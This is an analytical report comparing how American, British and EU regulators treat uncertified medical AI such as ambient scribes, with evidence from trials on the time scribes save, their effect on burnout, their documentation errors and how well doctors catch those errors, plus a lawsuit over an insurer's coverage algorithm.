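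In April 2026 FDA refused a petition to exempt certain radiology AI from premarket review. The refusal is consistent with the January guidance, which allows software to turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report, and even recommend a diagnosis, without premarket review. Software that analyses the scan to produce those findings still needs review. AI that reads scans has long been regulated as a device, so the refusal suggests that familiarity with a technology does not by itself persuade FDA to stop reviewing it.

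### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA wrote the January guidances for software in general. The decision support guidance mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as a request for feedback. The paper is not draft guidance and does not change policy. FDA left open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas.

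The paper's main proposal is to judge risk along two axes. The first is what a function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on it:

- The function gives information without directing anyone to act. A risk score for a future cardiovascular event belongs here.
- It gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
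- It takes action under a health care professional's supervision.
- It takes action entirely on its own.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Risk rises along both axes, so an autonomous system that does trivial tasks might pose less risk than a chatbot that wrongly tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. A continuum suits conversation, because a chatbot can move from general information to firm advice within a few sentences, but it makes products harder to sort into four positions.

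The cardiovascular score also shows that the new scheme does not match the older tests. The score is "non-directive" in the discussion paper, but the same kind of score fails the third criterion of the decision support guidance because it is too specific. These descriptions are compatible, since a score can be specific without being an instruction. However, a maker could not use the scheme's axes to work out whether its software was a device.

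The August paper does not help with that question, which Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls a threshold issue for many developers. FDA acknowledges that healthcare organisations use generative AI for many functions, "some or all of which may not be" the focus of its oversight, but does not say which. Covington adds that FDA has not explained how the axes relate to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence it would expect for each combination of activity and harm. The paper therefore leaves the law unchanged for the peripheral uses relevant here.

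Most of FDA's paper concerns how to regulate products that count as devices. Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in it in *Regulating a Moving Target*. FDA suggests a "competency-based" review, loosely modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The maker would first run the system on standard tests, then confirm its performance with real patient data, simulated patients or clinical studies. One option is shadow deployment, in which the system runs alongside normal care. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that this would come easily, because FDA has allowed for such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

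### Disagreements in the comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks FDA to decide whether a product is a device, using the exclusions in section 520(o), before assessing its risk. It also wants objective criteria for placing a product on each axis, arguing that two makers could otherwise describe similar products differently. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The three versions of the cardiovascular score suggest that the existing rules already create some of that incentive.

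Tools for patients are another point of dispute. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such tools may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. The Chamber objects to presuming that they are riskier, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is reasonable, but FDA's concern remains because even the first tool could mislead a patient into thinking that the appointment can wait.

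The Chamber asks FDA to consider the harm from sending people to seek care they do not need, as well as the harm from failing to send those who do need it. A system designed only to avoid missed emergencies could fill emergency departments with healthy people.

Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But the exclusion for decision support depends on doctors being able to judge each recommendation for themselves. If doctors cannot properly evaluate generative AI, their independent review is a weaker safeguard than lawmakers assumed.

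There is even less agreement on how to test the systems. The Chamber would rather test each device on the tasks it is meant to perform than certify a general "competency", which could imply human-like ability. Lenz thinks the proposed tests are largely new names for checks device makers already do. In her view, FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should define acceptable performance for a system whose answers vary.

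A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the feedback would inform future guidance. In early November, FDA was still planning to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington warns that this could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

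## Where do Britain and the European Union draw the line?

Neither Britain nor the EU has a list of excluded software like the one Congress wrote in 2016. A maker there can avoid outside review only if its product is not a device or is in class I.

Britain's medical device regulations still take their risk classes from a 1993 EU directive, which the EU has since replaced with the stricter Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so a company that sells software throughout the United Kingdom has to comply with both sets of rules.

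### NHS England changes its position

NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, at first took a stricter view of scribes than the regulator now does. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, it considered a product that only turned speech into text unlikely to be a device, because a clinician could easily check the result. It thought a product that also used generative AI to summarise the conversation probably was one. This covered nearly all scribes, since their purpose is to turn a conversation into a shorter note.

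The distinction was sensible as a judgement about risk. Anyone with the recording can check a transcript word by word, but a summary omits details, and a busy doctor may not notice that an allergy is missing. British law, however, classifies a product by its intended purpose, and a summary with no diagnostic purpose can still be hard to check.

MHRA published its guidance on 29 July 2026 and came to the opposite conclusion about summaries. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders that MHRA's chief executive also signed, confirmed this the same day. Products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review can now stay outside device law.

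The change probably did not remove any outside review before sale. Under the British classes, a scribe that only summarised would probably have been class I even as a device, so its maker could have declared compliance without an approved body. The maker now avoids registration with MHRA and the duties that continue after sale, such as reporting serious incidents, so MHRA has lost a way of learning about faults.

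NHS England tells hospital boards to know what their scribe can do, to review any new function that might turn it into a medical device, and to secure contractual rights to check its performance when the supplier updates the AI model. Reviewing new functions may be difficult if a supplier can switch on a feature for all its customers at once. Separate NHS safety standards apply even to scribes that are not devices.

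### One scribe in four versions

MHRA gives nine worked examples, and four of them can serve as versions of one product.

The plain version summarises a consultation for the clinician to review and adds nothing that the doctor and patient did not discuss. The MHRA does not consider it a device, even though the notes may well influence later decisions. Nor does it consider software that reproduces a medical text on a screen to be a device, even though doctors may consult the text while making a diagnosis.

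The maker can add quite a few functions without changing the scribe's legal status. Besides drafting letters, the scribe may sort information into a medication list or remind the clinician about data that seem to be missing. It may also suggest clinical codes, but only for terms that somebody used. The software can offer the code for type 2 diabetes if the doctor says "type 2 diabetes", but if it offers that code because the patient describes constant thirst, it has inferred a diagnosis and MHRA's example no longer covers it.

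The advertised version runs the same software, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment. That claim alone makes it a device.

MHRA also imagines a version with an "insights" option that suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatments. The maker labels the product as only documenting consultations and warns in the software that the insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. MHRA still considers the product a device, because the maker built the feature, displays it to users and discusses it in sales material.

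The autonomous version saves its transcript to the patient's record without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. It is a device because it makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make or oversee. MHRA does not say whether a scribe that filed its notes unreviewed but ordered no tests would also be a device. All of the non-device examples include a clinician's review, so a cautious maker would keep that step. Judged by purpose alone, though, a scribe without review would still only be documenting, even if its unchecked notes were dangerous.

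### Why a disclaimer does not help

A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" is only one piece of evidence about a product's purpose, and it cannot override features or advertising that imply the opposite. Otherwise, any company could sell diagnostic software without review by adding a line to its website.

MHRA also regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. It expects makers to remove a risk through design if they can, then add other protective measures, and only then consider warnings. For a scribe that should never suggest diagnoses, this means stopping the model from suggesting them, where possible, before telling doctors to ignore them. Makers should also consider what a reasonable user would expect, given how the product works and how they present it.

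### Which British devices need an approved body

A scribe that counts as a medical device needs an approved body only if it is in class IIa or higher. Under Rule 12 of the British classification, software is in class I unless another rule puts it in a higher class.

The rule most likely to do so is Rule 10, which puts software that allows "direct diagnosis" in class IIa. The phrase covers more than software that names a disease by itself. According to the MHRA, it includes software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, if the maker intends clinicians to rely on it when choosing treatment. A maker's claim that its software can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks is also enough. In a product for patients, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis.

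MHRA does not assign classes to the four versions of the scribe, but its rules suggest the following:

| Version | Device? | Likely class | Approved body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician to review | No | None | No |
| Same software, advertised as guiding diagnosis and treatment | Yes | IIa, because of the claim | Yes |
| Summary with suggested diagnoses | Yes | IIa if the suggestions are decisive or the maker claims they support diagnosis | Yes, in class IIa |
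| Agent that decides on tests and orders them | Yes | IIa, because it does a clinician's diagnostic work | Yes |

One sentence of advertising could therefore move a scribe from no device regulation to review by an approved body. Oddly, an agent acting alone would probably be in the same class as a tool that makes suggestions to a doctor. Rule 10 dates from 1993, long before software could plausibly order a blood test by itself. Its class IIb covers equipment that emits radiation for diagnosis or treatment, and devices that monitor vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger.

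### How the European Union decides what is a device

In the EU, the main guidance on software comes from a committee of national representatives that the European Commission chairs. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. It sets out five questions:

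1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it control or influence one?
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or losslessly compress them, or carry out a simple search?
4. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

If the answer to the second question is yes, device law applies and the remaining questions do not matter. Otherwise, the product is medical device software only if it passes all the other questions.

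A documentation scribe controls no device, does more than store speech, and works on an individual patient's consultation, so it falls outside device law only because it lacks a medical purpose, the subject of the last question. The group's examples of non-medical purposes are invoicing, staff planning, voice messaging and word processing, and a scribe resembles an elaborate word processor. But software that creates or modifies medical information can be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. The five questions do not mention summaries, so a maker has to infer how they apply, whereas MHRA addresses summaries directly.

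In the group's example, an ordinary voice recording system has no medical purpose, but an extension that enables it to detect dementia is medical device software. The "insights" option affects a British scribe's legal status in much the same way.

Under the guidance, the harm that software might do, including through a malfunction, "is not a criterion" for deciding whether it is a device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the maker works out the device's class.

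The EU also has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support, which can cover drug interaction warnings. The Medical Device Coordination Group counts software in an electronic patient record as a device if it analyses the patient's data to recommend therapy and warn about drug interactions.

### Rule 11 and its proposed replacement

Rule 11 of the EU regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if changes in the vital signs it monitors could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

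In practice, "all other software" is a small group. The Medical Device Coordination Group thinks providing information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is characteristic of all medical device software. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the broad wording has often pushed products into class IIa or IIb, where they need a notified body.

A scribe that suggests diagnoses would therefore be at least class IIa in the EU. It might be class III in an emergency department, where a missed heart attack can kill. The group puts software that analyses images for melanoma in class III. The same scribe would probably be class IIa in Britain.

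On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the rule as part of a wider revision of device law. The new version would put software in class I by default and list exceptions. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said at a conference that the aim is to match the class to the clinical risk and avoid high classes for software that has little effect on patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

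The Commission took the idea from a matrix by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators coordinate their rules. The matrix combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the part that the software plays in care. Read alongside the matrix, the Commission's draft gives these classes:

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
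|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to fall into lower classes, where it would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest, because almost all device software would still be at least class IIa.

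The draft's wording may explain the disagreement. It puts software for "a non-serious situation" in class IIa without specifying that the software must diagnose or treat. Taken literally, the exceptions cover critical, serious and non-serious situations, which leaves almost nothing in class I. Alkhayat admitted that turning a matrix into legal language was "very complicated" and invited suggestions. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from the industry association COCIR, argues that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are still too open to interpretation and proposes different wording.

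Either reading would probably give the same result for a scribe that suggests diagnoses. A scribe in general practice is used in consultations about chest pain as well as sore throats, and EU law applies the strictest class that fits. The scribe would need assessment by a notified body unless its maker restricted it to minor conditions.

The revision is not yet law. Member states broadly welcomed the proposal, but several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La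 Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations. The association warned that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps. Testing companies have a commercial interest in independent checks, but that does not make the warning wrong. The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text.

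### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including requirements on data quality, risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A healthcare product can be classed as high-risk through device law or through a separate list of uses.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess the product. A scribe that needs a notified body because it suggests diagnoses is therefore high-risk. A documentation-only scribe is not high-risk because it is not a device, and neither are many class I devices, because their makers assess them without a third party. If the new Rule 11 moved a product from class IIa to class I, the product would no longer be subject to the notified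 body's review or the high-risk duties.

The separate list is in Annex III of the Act, and it applies whether or not the product is a medical device. It includes AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for public services, including healthcare. It also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, prioritising emergency calls, and assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance. The section on employment covers software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. A tool for planning hospital shifts could therefore be high-risk, even though staff planning is a standard example of software that is not a device.

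An eligibility tool does not diagnose anyone, but a mistake can leave someone without treatment. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers such tools because of the decisions they affect, a test that device law does not use. Emergency triage is less clearly administrative, since software that ranks patients by their symptoms may well be a medical device too.

The Act exempts a listed system from the full set of duties if it does not profile people and poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. For the healthcare uses described here, the provider checks its own compliance with the Act instead of having a notified body certify it. An eligibility tool thus has far more legal duties than a scribe, but if it is not a device, it can still reach a hospital without outside review.

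### Later dates and an unsettled overlap

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, EU lawmakers postponed them because the necessary standards and guidance were not ready:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need third-party assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

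The negotiators provisionally agreed on these dates on 7 May 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the adopted law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

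The amendments also help makers who add peripheral AI functions to regulated devices. Taylor Wessing notes that an AI function that only assists users or makes a service more efficient will not be high-risk merely because it is part of a device, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that drafts reports inside a certified scanner might benefit, but it could still count as high-risk if an error in a report would be dangerous.

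Device makers had wanted much more, and their trade association, MedTech Europe, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. It argues that device law is already rigorous, so a second set of rules adds paperwork and delay without making patients safer. That is plausible where both sets of rules impose the same duties, and the Omnibus lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate device law.

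The proposed revision of device law gives the industry another chance to limit how the Act applies to devices. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the revision would move devices to a different section of the Act, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into device law, taking the Act into account. MedTech Europe blames the Council for keeping both sets of rules in May, but by June several member states supported limiting the Act in this way. How much protection patients would lose depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

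### The same scribe in three jurisdictions

A scribe that only documents consultations can probably avoid outside review in the United States, Britain and the EU. Its maker can be most confident in Britain, where the regulator has addressed this exact product. The three jurisdictions differ much more once the scribe also suggests diagnoses.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
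| Documentation only | Probably not a device, though no exclusion names scribes | Not a device, according to MHRA's examples | Probably not a device, judging from general guidance; not high-risk |
| With suggested diagnoses | No FDA review if it meets the four criteria or qualifies for enforcement discretion | Device, probably class IIa; approved body | Device, class IIa or higher; notified body; high-risk duties from August 2028 |

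Suppose the upgraded scribe gives the doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses and explains the evidence for each. An American hospital might be able to use this feature without outside review. A British hospital would probably have to wait for an approved body to review it, and an EU hospital for a notified body. Companies therefore have a reason to release such features in the United States first. Under a policy of starting with whatever needs no certification, British and EU hospitals would be limited mostly to paperwork, while American hospitals could begin with some clinical advice.

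## How well and how safely do uncertified tools work?

AI scribes have some of the best evidence among AI tools that need no certification. The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covers 13 studies of their effect on workload and burnout. The two strongest are randomised trials.

Research on scribes gives fair support to the premise that benefits show quickly, although doctors seem to feel more relief than one would expect from their computer records. There is much less evidence for the premise that mistakes do little harm, because the trials were too small and too short to detect rare injuries.

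### Minutes saved

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another AI scribe called Nabla, or write notes as usual for two months, starting in November 2024. Their paper, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), reports that Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, while DAX made no significant difference. According to UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The usual-care group also became 18 seconds faster, so the scribe itself may account for only about 23 seconds of the reduction.

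These averages include visits in which the physician did not use the scribe. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so the saving per recorded visit could be larger. Such low use also suggests that many physicians did not think a scribe was worth using for every patient.

The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller but lasted longer. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory reports average savings of 21 minutes a day in writing notes and 30 minutes a day in after-hours work. However, Afshar and Baumann found that their method of converting computer logs to a standard eight-hour day had created some false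 extreme values. When they excluded the highest values, clinicians still saved about 20 minutes a day on notes, but the saving in after-hours work fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

Non-randomised studies give similar figures. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with nearly 6,800 who did not, at five American institutions. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) found in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* that frequent users in Hawaii saved 13.6 minutes a day. A quarter of an hour a day is a reasonable working estimate, though the pooled result in the systematic review is also compatible with no saving.

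The time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. Most of these clinicians had previously typed or dictated their own notes. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, Morey and colleagues found that doctors in an emergency department spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces human scribes may therefore save money but give its doctors more work. Wisconsin has since reduced the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and cut its costs by $4.4 million.

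Aslim and colleagues report a much larger effect on output. In the network they studied, access to Abridge raised it by about 20%, measured in the units that American health systems use to value physicians' work. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month, and about three more visits a month fell into the most complex billing categories. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that Rotenstein and colleagues found only half an extra visit a week. Part of the 20% could come from fuller notes, which can justify a higher charge for the same visit. Aslim and colleagues reject that explanation because they think the notes simply record more of the care that physicians gave, but it is hard to tell from billing data alone whether care became more complex or was just documented more fully.

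### Burnout and attention to patients

The results for burnout look better than those for time. At UCLA, physicians with either scribe scored about 7% better on a burnout scale than those without one. At Wisconsin, the burnout score fell by about 20%, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's threshold for significance.

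All of these scores come from clinicians who knew whether they had a scribe, and the Wisconsin trial admitted only people willing to use one. Hope and novelty could explain some of the improvement. The UCLA researchers say larger trials must confirm their burnout results. In Hawaii, the proportion of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. A larger before-and-after study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, recorded a fall from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but it had no comparison group.

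If the improvement in burnout is real, saved time is probably not the main reason. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-institution study's senior author, thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. The Hawaiian results also suggest that doctors overestimate the time they save. The share who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 32% to 8%, but computer logs for the frequent users showed that after-hours work fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant.

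Patients may notice less of this than doctors expect. The Hawaiian clinicians felt much more able to give patients their undivided attention, but the share of frequent users' patients who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully barely changed, from 92.6% to 93.2%. Scores were already so high that they had little room to improve, so patients may still have benefited. Still, the result weakens the idea that scribes will visibly transform the consultation and make patients grateful to AI.

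### Errors in the drafts

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate AI-drafted notes from their own consultations. The physicians looked for omissions, inventions ("hallucinations"), and things actually said that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. They also scored, from 0 to 5, how dangerous each error would be if left uncorrected.

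The physicians found no problems in 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, but 19 drafts contained at least one error scored 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another incorrectly listed a patient as having diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts that the scribe produced in two months contained an error scored this high. This is a rough estimate because the physicians were volunteers and many rated fewer drafts than requested.

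Other researchers have counted errors in different ways. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clinicians after a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of Gold Coast Hospital in Australia. Ontario, Canada, tested 20 scribes on simulated consultations before approving them for purchase, and Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* gives the results. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences.

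| Source | Unit counted | Inventions | Omissions or other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts | 11.5% of drafts | Omissions in 18%; potentially serious errors of any kind in 5.3% |
| Memon and colleagues | 43 clinicians | 47% had seen one | 16% had seen bias |
| Canadian HR Reporter | 20 products | 9 products | 12 recorded the wrong drug; 17 missed mental health details |
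| *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* | Nearly 13,000 sentences | About 1.5% | Omission rate of 3.5% |

Error rates differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. If 1.5% of sentences contain an invented statement and these are distributed at random, more than a third of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, adds that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include inconsistencies and omissions. A supplier may therefore advertise an accurate 1% error rate that gives a hospital very little information.

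The best-known figure from the Gold Coast trial, 58%, measures the overlap in words between the draft and the final note in 21 pairs. The study's summary states that clinicians accepted 58% of outputs without modification, which sounds as if they left more than half of the notes untouched. Word overlap is also a poor measure of safety, as the study's own example shows. A draft with an overlap of about 62% advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line but added a daily dose of amoxicillin until the patient's operation, which the draft had not mentioned.

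Omissions by AI scribes may be a bigger problem than inventions. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcripts, drafts and final notes of 248 cases in Melbourne. Doctors added about eight times as many words as they deleted. Of their 872 additions, 722 contained information that the scribe had captured in the transcript but left out of the draft. The researchers used a language model to match additions with transcripts, which may have introduced some mistakes. At least one author is affiliated with the scribe's maker.

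Doctors' notes are also imperfect. A senior clinician on the Gold Coast project compared 18 AI drafts with the notes doctors wrote for the same appointments. The doctors' notes were slightly more accurate, but the drafts were more thorough, better organised and scored higher overall. At Wisconsin, professional coders found that diagnosis codes matched the documentation better when clinicians used the scribe. A scribe could therefore improve the average note while introducing mistakes that a doctor would be unlikely to make, such as recording an examination that never happened.

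### How a wrong note becomes a wrong decision

An error in a draft harms nobody until someone acts on it. That would usually happen in four steps:

1. The scribe leaves out something important or adds something untrue.
2. A hurried clinician signs the draft without noticing.
3. The error becomes part of the patient's record, from which staff and software copy it into letters, codes and summaries.
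4. Another clinician, who was not at the consultation, relies on it.

One of the Davis drafts left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. If the doctor had signed it, a colleague seeing the same patient three months later might reasonably have assumed that the fatigue was new and that the patient had not reported weight loss, and so waited before ordering tests for cancer. An invented drug allergy, which Gold Coast clinicians also reported, could have a more immediate effect by leading a doctor to avoid the best antibiotic.

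The scribe itself can also repeat the mistake. Abridge draws on earlier notes, so a false diagnosis of diabetes in one signed note could reappear in the next, and after a few visits the repetition might look like confirmation. The health systems studied by Aslim and colleagues and by Harvey and colleagues delete recordings and transcripts after 30 days. This protects privacy, but nobody can then correct the error by checking what the patient said.

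No one knows how often all four steps occur. The UCLA researchers recorded one mild adverse event, which is only partly reassuring. Physicians in that trial used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits. If scribes seriously harmed one patient in every 10,000 visits, the researchers would have had about a one in five chance of seeing no such case, even if they spotted every injury. At that rate, scribes would seriously harm a thousand patients over ten million visits. A two-month trial would also miss harm that appears a year later at another hospital.

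### How often doctors catch the errors

Almost everyone who defends scribes relies on the doctor's review, and there is some evidence that review works. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But that software only turns speech into text, and its errors often look like nonsense. A language model's errors are harder to spot because they usually read like normal sentences. Omissions are harder still, because the reader has to remember what is missing.

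An experiment with another peripheral tool gave a worse result. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the participants did not deal adequately with the errors. Doctors might do better with a scribe because they took part in the conversation, though they might remember little of it after a day of 25 patients.

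Researchers mostly know how much doctors edit AI scribes' drafts, which is a poor guide to which errors they catch. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, though most drafts had no errors to correct. The supplier provided the editing figures, and Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the dangerous errors remained in signed notes.

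Aslim and colleagues found that physicians accept a larger share of the AI scribe's text as they gain experience. They think physicians learn to structure conversations to suit the scribe, but growing complacency would produce the same pattern. One Gold Coast doctor expected complacency, saying, "I know that busy doctors don't check things".

Careful checking could also use up the time that the scribe saves. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Before they had a scribe, UCLA physicians spent about that long on a whole note, though the settings are too different for an exact comparison. A Gold Coast doctor who could not remember whether something in a draft had happened concluded that double-checking might take as long as writing the note.

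Software can do some of the checking. Abridge runs a second model that compares each draft with the transcript and corrects or removes unsupported claims. In the company's own tests, this model detected 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. However, a model designed to detect unsupported claims may not detect omissions. Hospitals also have no independent figures for comparing suppliers' systems.

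### Algorithms in insurers' coverage decisions

A scribe affects care through a doctor who reads the note. Software that helps an insurer decide what to pay for can affect care more directly, even though it doesn't diagnose anyone. A well-known example is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

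In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and ended payment too early. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the following year. The families also allege that more than 90% of appeals against such denials succeed, and they call this the algorithm's error rate. But few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the true error rate could be much lower. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

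*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee report that drew on UnitedHealthcare's records, found that the insurer refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. These figures do not show how many refusals resulted from an algorithm or how many were wrong. In February 2025, a judge allowed the families' contract claims to proceed and dismissed several others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

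The case does not prove that an algorithm denied Lokken his care, but it shows how serious such a denial could be, since a frail patient without coverage may have to go home or pay thousands of dollars a month. The safeguards that followed came from outside device law. Medicare told the private companies that run many of its plans to consider each patient's circumstances and not to refuse care based on an algorithm's prediction alone. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

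### What still protects patients

Other laws still apply to a tool that is not a medical device. Most of them protect patients' information or assign responsibility, and few address whether the tool works.

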